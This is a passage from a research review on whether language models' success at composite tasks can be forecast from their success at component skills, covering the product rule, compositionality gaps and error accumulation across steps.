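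Michaud and colleagues suggest the same approach for language models, but it requires knowing which skills a task needs and how often each one helps predict the training text. They tried to find skills automatically by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how a small model processed them. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, while the model's loss curve implied −1.08. These are compatible, since they put the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more, but the method is far too imprecise to predict when a particular skill will appear.

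The distribution of learning times is easier to extrapolate than the time for one skill. A developer can use it to estimate roughly how many more tokens a larger model will learn, but not which ones. The order of learning may help predict which ones. Wang and colleagues trained two models on different mixtures of easy and hard arithmetic problems and compared the order in which they learned nearly 6,000 examples. The correlation was 0.87, but the order was less consistent among examples that both models learned late, which are the ones a forecaster would most want to predict. Some of the agreement also arose because both models learned short problems before long ones.

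For language models, Liu and colleagues object that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent, and they study whether models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that need them. The training mixture also affects how quickly a model learns. In another arithmetic experiment, Wang and colleagues took a partly trained model and raised the share of problems that it was about to learn by 10 percentage points. Depending on the stage of training, the model reached a target loss between 2.3 and 5.6 times as fast. A developer who changes the training data can therefore make a model learn a skill much sooner, and a forecast based on the old data would not account for this.

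## What counts as a component, and how combined skills should scale in theory

Knowing when a model will learn each skill helps to predict a task only if somebody knows which skills the task needs. A list of components can support a forecast if it meets three conditions:

1. The components are jointly sufficient, so a model that gets all of them right completes the task.
2. Testers measure each component in the form in which the task requires it.
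3. The forecaster fixes the list before learning how well models do on the whole task.

A list that meets all three is a valid decomposition. Fixing the list early matters because anyone can explain a result afterwards. Suppose the product rule predicts 80% and a model completes only 20% of the tasks. Adding a component called "coordination", with a success rate of 25%, makes the figures agree but does not help predict the next model's score.

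### Why multiplication is hard to break down

A task can often be split into steps in more than one way, and different splits can lead to different forecasts. To work out 47 × 86 by long multiplication, a model needs four single-digit products and about six carries and additions. It could also multiply 86 by 50 to get 4,300, multiply 86 by 3 to get 258, and subtract to get 4,042. If the model gets each of the ten small steps right 97% of the time and each of the three larger ones right 85% of the time, the product rule gives a 74% chance of success for long multiplication and 61% for the other method. The forecaster therefore has to know which method the model will use, and a larger model may not use the same one as a smaller model.

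Leaving out one component can make the forecast far too high. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes about 45 small operations. If a model gets each of them right 99.5% of the time, the forecast success rate is 80%. But long multiplication also requires shifting the second, third and fourth rows to the left. If the model shifts each row correctly only 60% of the time, its true success rate is 17%.

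The form of the test matters too. Many models can answer 7 × 8 from memory, but in the middle of a long calculation a model has to find the right two digits, multiply them, add the carry from the previous step and write the result in the right place. A model that answers without any working also has to write the leftmost digit first, even though that digit can depend on carries from all the columns to its right.

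The prompt can also change which components a task requires of the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that can add and becomes able to multiply when the prompt explains and demonstrates the whole procedure. With such a prompt, the model doesn't need to know the procedure beforehand.

Even a task that researchers build from known parts can be broken down in more than one way. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, asked models to write short programs that transform grids of coloured cells. Mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally takes two operations, but rotating it by 180 degrees gives the same result in one. Ma and Anand had to filter out such programs before they could measure whether models were combining operations.

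Even an incomplete list of a task's components can put an upper limit on how often a model succeeds. If every way of completing the task requires a certain component, a model can't complete the task more often than it gets that component right, whether or not failures are independent. The limit doesn't apply if the task can be completed without that component.

### Barak's objection

The survey *Foundational Challenges* claims that researchers could predict a whole capability from its skills if they had a valid decomposition. Anwar and colleagues doubt that anyone will have one for many important capabilities, citing *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Barak gives the reason mentioned earlier, that people often cannot break a task down until they have solved it. He concludes that even a precise prediction of a model's loss might not reveal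 which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

A tester can list the intermediate results in a known mathematical proof and ask a model to prove each one, but this leaves out the difficulty of thinking of those results, because the questions state them. For an unproved conjecture, finding the right intermediate results may be most of the work. This problem is less serious for routine work, such as fixing common software faults, where records of people or earlier models doing the job show the steps. It is most serious for abilities that no model has yet shown, which are often the ones forecasters most want to predict.

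### Why a combined skill can appear late

The survey bases its conditional claim on two studies from 2023. One of them, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually turning random noise into a picture. Each training picture showed one circle or triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. The pictures covered only four of the eight combinations: large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one property. The researchers then asked the model for the missing combinations. The hardest was a small blue triangle, which differs from every training picture in at least two properties.

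The model learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the training data, but it still drew most things in red, the more common colour. At about the 20th pass, it began to use blue correctly for the missing combinations that differed from a training picture in only one property. It drew small blue triangles correctly only at about the 40th pass. Okawa and colleagues call this multiplicative emergence. The combined skill depends on the product of the individual skills, so it stays weak until the slowest one (here colour) catches up.

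This experiment could not test the product rule, because the rule was part of the score. The researchers multiplied three classifiers' estimates of the probabilities that a picture had the right shape, colour and size. They followed one model through training, so the results concern prediction across checkpoints, not across model sizes. The experiment does show that one late skill can make a whole combination appear suddenly. It also shows that testing a component in the wrong form can mislead a forecaster, since someone who had tested colour on the easier combinations would have expected small blue triangles about 20 passes too early. The order of learning was similar but less regular for photographs of celebrities, which varied in gender, hair colour and smile.

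Okawa and colleagues also offer a simple formula. If a model has a chance p of learning each of n skills at every time step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has learned them all after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 5%, this chance passes 50% after 14 steps for one skill, 24 for two, 36 for four and 49 for eight. Each doubling of the number of skills therefore adds only 10 to 13 steps, whereas doubling the length of the answer in the earlier example of the product rule multiplied the required parameters by ten. The results differ because the chance of still lacking a skill shrinks exponentially in this formula, while the loss in the earlier example fell only as a small power of model size. How fast the requirements grow as more skills are combined thus depends on how each skill improves, as well as on the multiplication.

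### From average loss to combinations of skills

The other study, *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023), connects skills to the average loss without listing them. Arora and Goyal use a bipartite graph, a diagram with all skills on one side and a huge number of short texts on the other. Lines connect each text to the skills a reader needs to understand it. For example, one text might say that city councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, an understanding of causes, and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

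Multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood each text. Its competence at a skill is its success rate on the texts connected to that skill, and its competence at a combination of skills is its success rate on the texts connected to all of them. The theory assumes that errors on these questions closely track the model's avoidable loss, and that each text requires a random selection of skills.

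Because the selection is random, only a limited share of skills can have error rates far above the model's overall rate. Suppose each text requires eight skills and a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. Whichever texts those are, the simplest version of the theorem guarantees that for at least 80% of skills, the model makes mistakes on no more than about 31% of the texts that need that skill. If each text requires 16 skills, this limit falls to about 24%.

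To extend the result to combinations of skills, Arora and Goyal join k separate texts into one. A model that makes mistakes on a small fraction of single texts will make mistakes on up to k times that fraction of joined texts. Cutting its avoidable loss by a factor of k lowers the error rate on joined texts to the original rate for single texts. The same theorem then guarantees the same competence on combinations of k skills as it did on single skills before the cut.

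The product rule involves the same tradeoff. The probability of success on k tokens is exp(−kℓ), where ℓ is the loss per token, so dividing ℓ by k lets a model complete k tokens as reliably as it used to complete one. In the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, increasing both parameters and data tenfold, which takes about 100 times the compute, roughly halves the avoidable loss.

| Parameters and data, each | Compute | Avoidable loss | Skills combined at the original guarantee |
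|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | × 1 | 1 | 1 |
| × 10 | × 100 | 1/2 | 2 |
| × 100 | × 10,000 | 1/4 | 4 |
| × 1,000 | × 1,000,000 | 1/8 | 8 |

With 10,000 skills, there are about 10^32 ways to choose eight in order, far more than any training text could contain. The theory therefore implies that a large enough model will be competent at many combinations that were absent from its training text.

However, the proof counts skills as combined if they occur anywhere in the joined texts, even if the texts are unrelated. This is closer to doing several things in a row without a mistake than to using several skills on one problem. The difference may matter in practice. *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024) reports that models tend to combine skills well when the skills apply to different parts of the input, especially if the skills are simple. Larger models did not necessarily do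 better on combinations where models struggled at first.

The assumption of random mixing is also strong, since some skills usually occur together in real text and others almost never do. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that loss may fall at different rates in different subjects, that their guarantee covers only text like the training data, and that models may fail to learn some skills and combinations. Their theory avoids Barak's objection because it describes most combinations instead of a particular one, so a forecaster cannot use it to find out whether a model will have the combination a specific task needs.

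### What Skill-Mix tested

Arora and Goyal then worked with Yu, Kaur and colleagues on *Skill-Mix* (2023), which tests how many skills a model can combine. A program randomly picks k skills from a list of 101, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and one of 100 topics, such as sewing. The model has to demonstrate all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences on that topic. GPT-4 graded the answers, giving full marks only to those that showed every skill, stayed on topic, made sense and were short enough. The table shows how often models from 2023 got full marks on the best of three attempts.

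| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion parameters | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 22% | 5% | 2% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

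The larger LLaMA-2 models generally did better, as the theory predicts. But the results cannot confirm that ten times the scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine, because all three models were trained on the same data, and the theory requires the data to grow with the parameters.

Yu and colleagues also recorded the share of the requested skills that each answer showed, counting it as zero if the answer broke one of the other rules. For GPT-4, this share was 96% with two skills and 84% with six. Under the product rule, six skills at 84% each would give full marks 35% of the time, fairly close to the actual 29%. But a forecaster with only the 96% from the two-skill test would have predicted 78%. Most of that error arises because GPT-4 showed each skill less reliably when it had to combine more of them.

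Yu and colleagues also estimated how often the combinations would occur in training text. They concluded that most of GPT-4's correct six-skill answers probably contained a combination of skills and topic that it had not seen. This supports the theory's claim about unseen combinations, but the estimate assumes that skills occur independently in text, and they checked this assumption only for pairs.

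### When some combinations teach the rest

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later studied how many combinations a model has to see before it can handle the others, in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*. They consider tasks with T steps and D possible operations at each step, which makes D^T tasks. They prove that, under certain conditions, a learner can master all of them from about D × ln(100DT) randomly chosen tasks.

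They tested this on small transformers. Each task was to determine whether certain secret positions in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones, and the model had to infer the positions from examples. With 15 digits and seven secret positions, there are 6,435 possible tasks. When the models wrote down a running result after each secret position, training on about 122 tasks was enough for more than 95% accuracy on the rest. In a simpler version with only 45 tasks, models that gave the answer directly did little better than chance on new tasks, however many they had trained on. The same problem therefore decomposes into seven choices among 15 positions when the model writes down running results, but is a single choice among 6,435 sets of positions when it doesn't.

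The choice of training tasks also matters. In a version with ten digits and three secret positions, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed every training task in which digit 5 was in the second secret position. Accuracy on the removed tasks was 45.6%, about the same as guessing. When they removed every task that used both 4 and 6, accuracy on the removed tasks was 96.2%. The models could combine two digits they had only seen separately, but could not use a digit in a position where they had never seen it.

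*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found similar limits in simple networks that learned tasks built from shared modules. Larger networks and more training tasks led to success on unseen combinations if the training tasks covered the modules well enough. Every module had to appear, and no group of modules could appear only separately from the rest. The paper also proved that the number of neurons needed grows linearly with the number of modules, even though the number of combinations grows exponentially. The proof shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it.

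Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to recognize two properties of an image, such as colour and shape. Training on a wider variety of combinations improved accuracy on new ones, but adding more images of familiar combinations did not. They proved that two combinations for each value of a property are enough to generalize to the rest if the network represents an image as the sum of a separate part for each property. With ten colours and ten shapes, that would be 20 combinations out of 100. But networks developed this structure only when the training data were already very varied. Two models with the same number of parameters and the same amount of data can therefore differ in how well they combine skills, and a scaling law based on those two quantities would not predict the difference.

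Longer chains can also require more training tasks than the theory predicts. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained models to translate a word through a series of languages, such as English to French to German. With four languages, the formula implies that going from 5 steps to 10 requires only 9% more training tasks. In the experiment, the number of tasks needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, so it would double. They suggest that errors build up along the chain. Their theorem assumes unlimited examples of each training task, which let the learner identify every step perfectly. With limited examples, each step is less reliable, and the product rule implies that a longer chain needs more reliable steps. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) also derives linear growth with the number of steps, but in the error of a learner that ignores how the task breaks down.

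Language models that have practised individual skills cannot necessarily combine them. Ma and Anand tested this with a programming language that their models could not use beforehand. After training only on single operations, the models solved at most 2.2% of two-step problems, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for correct programs, did not teach them to combine operations. Adding 100 examples that required two steps raised the success rate of a model with 8 billion parameters to 18%, but two-step examples that a single operation could replace left it at 1% or less. After training on 250 examples that required two steps, the model still solved only 2.2% of three-step problems. The kind and number of examples both affected success more than model size did. With 100 two-step examples, going from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters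 raised success on two-step problems from 17% to 25%, while going from 100 to 250 examples raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success from 18% to 34%.

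## Tests of whether combined tasks follow from their components

The third of the five premises is that combining the components adds no difficulty. Researchers can test it by measuring the same models' performance on the components and on the composite task.

### The order in which tasks appear

Liu and colleagues tracked the performance of nine models on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones during training. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The simple tasks included forming a plural, translating a word and converting it to capitals. The composite tasks chained two or three such operations. In one, a model had to make "child" plural, convert it to capitals and reverse it, giving "NERDLIHC". In the main analysis, a task counted as having emerged when a model reached 80% accuracy on it.

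Tasks emerged in a similar order in different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in 3 it emerged before both.

These 22 exceptions are surprising, since a model should not be able to do a task before it can do its parts. The form of the tests probably explains some of them. All three cases where the composite came first involved finding a first letter. The simple test asked for the first letter of a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites asked for the first letter of a single word. Some composites also allow shortcuts. "Hello" and its Spanish translation "hola" both begin with h, so a model can give the first letter of the translation without translating.

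The 54 cases in the expected order only weakly support the product rule. Any rule under which a model does no better on the whole task than on any of its steps predicts the same order. The checkpoints were also far apart, and ties counted as the expected order.

### A forecast with the right shape and the wrong level

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict each composite task's accuracy throughout training from the accuracy of other tasks. They gave more weight to tasks that produced similar activity inside the model. They scored the predictions by mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predicted and true accuracy, and by R², which is the squared correlation between the two curves, where 1 is a perfect score.

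When the other tasks included composites, R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models, and the error averaged 10.5 percentage points. With simple tasks alone, the average R² fell only from 0.75 to 0.69, but the average error rose to 24 points. In the largest model, R² rose from 0.84 to 0.86 even though the error grew from 10 points to 24.

The two measures can disagree this much because a correlation depends on whether two curves rise and fall together, not on how high they are. Suppose a task's true accuracy at five checkpoints is 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 60%, and the forecast is 24%, 34%, 54%, 74% and 84%. R² is 1, although every prediction is 24 points too high. A forecaster would expect the model to reach 50% by the third checkpoint, but it gets there at the fourth. The simple tasks therefore helped to predict when the model would improve on a composite task, but not how accurate it would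 be.

Liu and colleagues attribute the larger error to a bottleneck in combining skills. But removing the composites also removed some tasks very similar to the ones being predicted, which could also have increased the error. For example, accuracy on plurals in small letters is easier to predict if accuracy on plurals in capitals is known. Liu and colleagues also did not multiply the components' success rates, so the 24-point error does not measure how wrong the product rule would have been.

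The method has two other limits as a forecasting tool. Liu and colleagues left out composite tasks whose accuracy hardly changed, mostly reversal tasks that stayed at zero, so the results cover only the other 26. They also measured internal activity only on questions the model had answered correctly, so a forecaster would need a model that can already do the composite task at least occasionally.

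### A jump at the last step

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) recorded the step at which models failed. It tested 20 models on two sets of 50 questions. In a question from one set, someone says on Korea's National Foundation Day in 1993 that their birthday was the day before yesterday, and the model must give the lunar calendar date for three days after that birthday. The steps are to recall that the holiday falls on 3 October, count back to 1 October, count forward to 4 October, and convert that date to the lunar calendar. In the other set, the model must work out a person's zodiac sign from clues about age, schooling and politeness. GPT-4o graded the answers and identified the first mistake in each.

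Smaller models scored close to zero on whole questions, and scores then rose sharply with training compute. For each step, Son and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of all but the five best models. The lines accurately predicted those five models' results at every step except the last. Because the last zodiac step is simple division, which is unlikely to be an emergent ability, Son and colleagues suggest that the jump came from errors accumulating over the steps.

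Their detailed results do not fit this explanation well. The score at each step is the share of answers with no mistake up to that point, so it already includes accumulated errors. If accumulation caused the jump, a jump should have appeared at the intermediate steps too. The table groups the models by their success rate on the last step alone, which is the final score divided by the score one step earlier.

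| Questions | Models | Answers correct before the last step | Also correct at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar dates | DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1 | 94 | 64 (68%) |
| Lunar dates | The other 16 | 135 | 13 (10%) |
| Zodiac signs | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1, o1-mini | 77 | 76 (99%) |
| Zodiac signs | The other 16 | 105 | 50 (48%) |

Grouping the models by their results exaggerates the contrast, but it also appears in individual models. OpenAI's o1-mini reached the last step of 16 date questions without a mistake and converted none of the dates correctly. DeepSeek-V3 did so on 20 questions and converted 16 of the dates correctly. If Qwen2.5-32B had converted dates as reliably as GPT-4o, it would have scored about 20% on the date questions instead of zero.

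The jump therefore seems to come mainly from the last step. Accumulated errors matter more for the smallest models, one of which reached the last step on only three date questions, too few to tell whether it could convert dates. All these figures depend on GPT-4o's grading, and any earlier mistake it missed would count against the last step. Son and colleagues also did not test date conversion alone, so the weaker models may have been unable to convert dates at all, or may have failed only when the conversion was part of a longer problem.

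### Facts that models know but do not combine

To test whether models can combine facts they know, Press and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 models questions that required two facts, and also asked for each fact alone. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong among those where it knows both facts. If combining added no difficulty, the gap would be zero. The gap persisted in models of up to 175 billion parameters, according to *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026).

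Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test on newer models and more kinds of task, such as giving the birth year of a book's author or the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word. They compared models on four tasks with 100 questions each. In the Llama 3 family, the gap narrowed from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, but it did not narrow between 70 billion and 405 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion.

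The gap also varied widely by task, ranging from 20% to 100% over 18 tasks for the Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. The share of questions on which this model got both components right did not correlate with the share on which it also got the combination right, so component scores would not have helped predict which composite tasks it could do.

Part of the reason may be that models do not always work through the component steps. When Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside the same model, they could usually detect the English opposite before the Spanish word appeared. But when the model gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director's name. The model seemed to go straight from the film to the year, so its success rates on the two separate facts may not matter much for the combined task.

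Models that write out their reasoning before answering have a smaller gap. DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so written reasoning may not account for the whole improvement.

### Training data and the second fact

To find out why models fail to combine facts, Karmim and colleagues trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered 97% of questions about single facts correctly, so the product rule predicts about 94% for questions that need two facts, such as when a person's friend was born. The models answered 1% of these correctly. The result was the same for models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters.

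Karmim and colleagues then added statements that combined two facts about some of the people to the training text. Accuracy on two-fact questions about these people rose to as much as 76%, but it stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else and on questions that needed three facts. The models seem to have learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced a similar failure to the second fact. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and some questions that combined them. The model could answer new combined questions if the second fact had already appeared as the second part of another combination, but failed if that fact had appeared only alone. The lower layers, which process the input first, still found the first answer correctly. The upper layers had not learned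 to look up the second fact, because when the model learned single facts, the lower layers had looked up the answers and the upper layers had only passed them on.

When Zhang and colleagues made the network run the same layers twice, it could use one lookup procedure for both facts, and its accuracy improved greatly on the pairs it had failed on. Large models may have a similar weakness. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that as models grow, they get better at looking up the first fact but hardly any better at looking up the second.

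Results for invented facts may underestimate how well models combine ordinary ones. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models could not combine two invented facts without written reasoning, but sometimes succeeded when one was real.

### Larger and newer models

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) uses an even simpler test, in which the prompt contains all the facts. Three sentences give birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as a person already mentioned, and the last asks for someone's birth year. When the prompt stated the answer directly, every model got at least 99% right. When finding the answer took two steps, only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of training data, did noticeably better than guessing, with about 50% right compared with an expected 33%. Most of this advantage disappeared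 when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. These models took about 5 × 10^22 operations to train.

The strongest models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions that chain real facts together. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. For example, one question required models to name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium.

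| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. This filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model more tokens to process before it responds. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt could not turn off that model's reasoning completely, and so rejected answers with visible reasoning. There is still a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

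Unlike the compositionality gap, these scores also count failures to recall single facts. Greenblatt separated recalling facts from combining them for Claude Opus 4.5 by putting tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt. With the question and tables repeated, Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three facts perfectly, and chains of four more than 75% of the time. So a much more capable model can reliably do what the 8-billion-parameter models could barely do, although the two tests differ somewhat.

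### Skills demonstrated in the prompt

A prompt can also teach the components through examples. *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* describes prompts in which an asterisk means "put this word in capitals" and brackets mean "swap these two words". The models saw examples of each operation alone and then had to do both at once. The table gives the accuracy of three Llama 2 models, with their sizes in billions of parameters. The product rule's prediction for the largest model is calculated from that model's accuracy on the two separate tasks. The last column gives the largest model's accuracy when the prompt contained examples of the combined task instead.

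| Skills combined | 7B | 13B | 70B | Product rule, 70B | Combined examples, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a word in capitals, add 1 to a number | 74% | 69% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Swap two words, use the past tense | 0% | 1% | 62% | 99% | 98% |
| Put words in capitals, swap them | 7% | 1% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two words, give their opposites | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65% | 37% |
| Find a remainder, add two numbers plus 1 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 39% | 12% |

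The product rule works well only in the first row, where each skill applies to a different part of the input. In the next two rows, the largest model could do both operations but often failed to infer from the separate examples that it should combine them. The last two combinations were hard even with examples of the combined task. In the first Llama family, accuracy at swapping words and changing their tense fell with size, from 57% with 7 billion parameters to 5% with 65 billion.

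*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* follows this up by testing 12 openly available models. The prompts included examples of each skill and of the combined task. Adding examples of the separate skills usually lowered accuracy on the combined task, because the models became more likely to apply only one skill. Showing the intermediate result in the combined examples helped some models and hurt others.

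Llama 2 70B had an average accuracy of 87% when the examples of each skill were labelled with the step they belonged to, compared with 81% with ordinary examples and 78% with intermediate results. Llama 3.3 70B, a stronger model, did about equally well with the labels (91%) and without them (92%), as long as the examples included intermediate results. The tests did not include the strongest models available at the time, such as GPT-5.

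### Learning to combine by practice

Reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills if they practise on combined problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After practice, models could solve puzzles with more numbers and build expressions with shapes not seen in training. They learned expressions that split evenly into smaller calculations before those with one long chain. Among expressions of the same depth, those with most of the calculation on the right-hand side remained difficult, so the number of steps alone does not determine how hard a combination is.

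In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models that practised chains of functions improved more on unfamiliar chains than models that practised single functions. Accuracy rose from 4.8% to 42.6% with chains and to 14.8% with single functions. In another experiment, reinforcement learning on only chains of three functions also made models better at single functions and at chains of up to eight. These results are consistent with the failure that Ma and Anand observed when their models practised only single operations.

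*Composition-RL* (2026) reports similar gains for a range of model sizes. The researchers trained models on two-part problems, each made by joining two existing problems, and then tested them on three-part problems.

| Parameters | Practice on ordinary problems | Practice on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

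With two-part practice, the smallest model did about as well as a model more than three times its size without it. A scaling curve for three-part problems based on models without this practice would therefore have badly underestimated models that had it, even with the same number of parameters.

These models did not need feedback on every step. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) likewise found that rewarding only the final output improved performance on new combinations.

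### Whether combining has its own scaling curve

One way to repair the product rule is to treat combining as another component:

P(s) = p1(s) × p2(s) × c(s)

Here c is the chance that a model succeeds at the combined task, given that it can do both parts alone, which equals 1 minus the compositionality gap. In the Llama 3 tests, c rose from 28% at 1 billion parameters to 61% at 405 billion. If a model got each of two facts right 95% of the time and c was 61%, it would answer about 55% of combined questions correctly, compared with 90% under the ordinary product rule.

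The success rate for combining therefore changes with scale, but no single curve describes all combinations. In the Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, c ranged from 0% to 80%, depending on the task. This rate can also change with the training data, the prompt and the use of written reasoning, even when the number of parameters stays the same. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) separates three difficulties within combining: longer chains, switching between skills, and using results from much earlier in the problem.

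A value of c measured on short combinations may not hold for longer ones either. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-fact questions right, which is consistent with handling each fact, including the combining, 77% of the time. At that rate it would get 46% of three-fact questions and 36% of four-fact questions right. It got 34% of the three-fact questions right, and its accuracy on four-fact questions was at or near chance. The questions differed in kind as well as in number of facts, which may explain some of the shortfall. Accuracy fell even more sharply in the models that Karmim and colleagues trained, from 76% on two facts to 1% on three.

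A forecaster has to set c in advance, like any other component, using results from smaller models or similar tasks. Such forecasts are best suited to tasks that models solve by writing out the steps, after training on similar combinations. Because the intermediate results appear in the text, a tester can measure each step at the point where the task requires it.

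## When failures at different steps are not independent

The last two of the five premises are that failures at different steps are independent and that the model cannot repair them. The product rule's forecast is too low if failures cluster on harder instances of a task, or if the model or the program running it repairs some mistakes. One mistake can also make the next more likely. This can make the forecast too high or too low, depending on how the forecaster measured the steps and how many errors the task allows.

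### Uneven difficulty

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time on half of a test's questions and 50% of the time on the other half. Over ten steps, it succeeds on 90% of the easy questions and 0.1% of the hard ones, for an average success rate of 45%. A forecaster who knew only the average step reliability, 74.5%, would raise it to the tenth power and predict 5%. Over 100 steps, the average success rate is 18% and the prediction is practically zero.

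When whole questions differ in difficulty, the error is always in this direction, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy questions. Differences between the steps of a single task have the opposite effect. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and the tenth succeeds 50% of the time, the model completes 46% of attempts, but raising the average step reliability of 94.1% to the tenth power gives a forecast of 54%. A forecaster can avoid both errors by multiplying the separate step rates within each question and then averaging over questions, but this takes many more measurements.

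Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, measured how accuracy falls with length on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and adding long numbers. They gave about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which reasoned before answering. A constant, independent error rate per token fitted the results badly. They propose instead that small inaccuracies in a model's attention build up over the input, by an amount that varies between inputs, and cause a wrong answer when they cross a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, the level of noise, and q, the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

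accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. The table uses r = 0.0001 and compares the formula with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 96% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.04% | practically 0% |

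A forecaster who saw 98% accuracy at length 50 and assumed a constant error rate would predict 93% at length 200, where the formula gives 22%. At very long lengths, the same assumption would make the forecast too low. The formula fitted most of the real tasks well but failed completely on one. Its second adjustable number also gives it an advantage over a constant rate.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

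In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) traced how errors spread through multi-step problems. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles, and a problem about picking numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. When models wrote out their working, they checked every intermediate result. They called an error local if the model got a step wrong despite correct inputs, and a propagation error if it did the step correctly on wrong inputs. Propagation errors were usually more common.

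The product rule already counts a task as failed after one wrong step, so the spread of that error to later steps does not by itself make the rule inaccurate. A bigger problem for the rule is that models can reach the right answer after a wrong step. When the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from their task-specific training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized many of the answers.

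A mistake can also make a model less reliable at later steps. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) reports an early sign of this in multiplication. Models predicted the last digit of a product more accurately when given the correct earlier digits than when they had written those digits themselves, even though the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied.

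*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures such effects with a running-sum task. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives one or more of the words, adds their values to a running total, and reports the new total. Because each turn specifies which words to add and the prompt contains their values, the task requires no planning or outside knowledge, only execution (carrying out a known plan). A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

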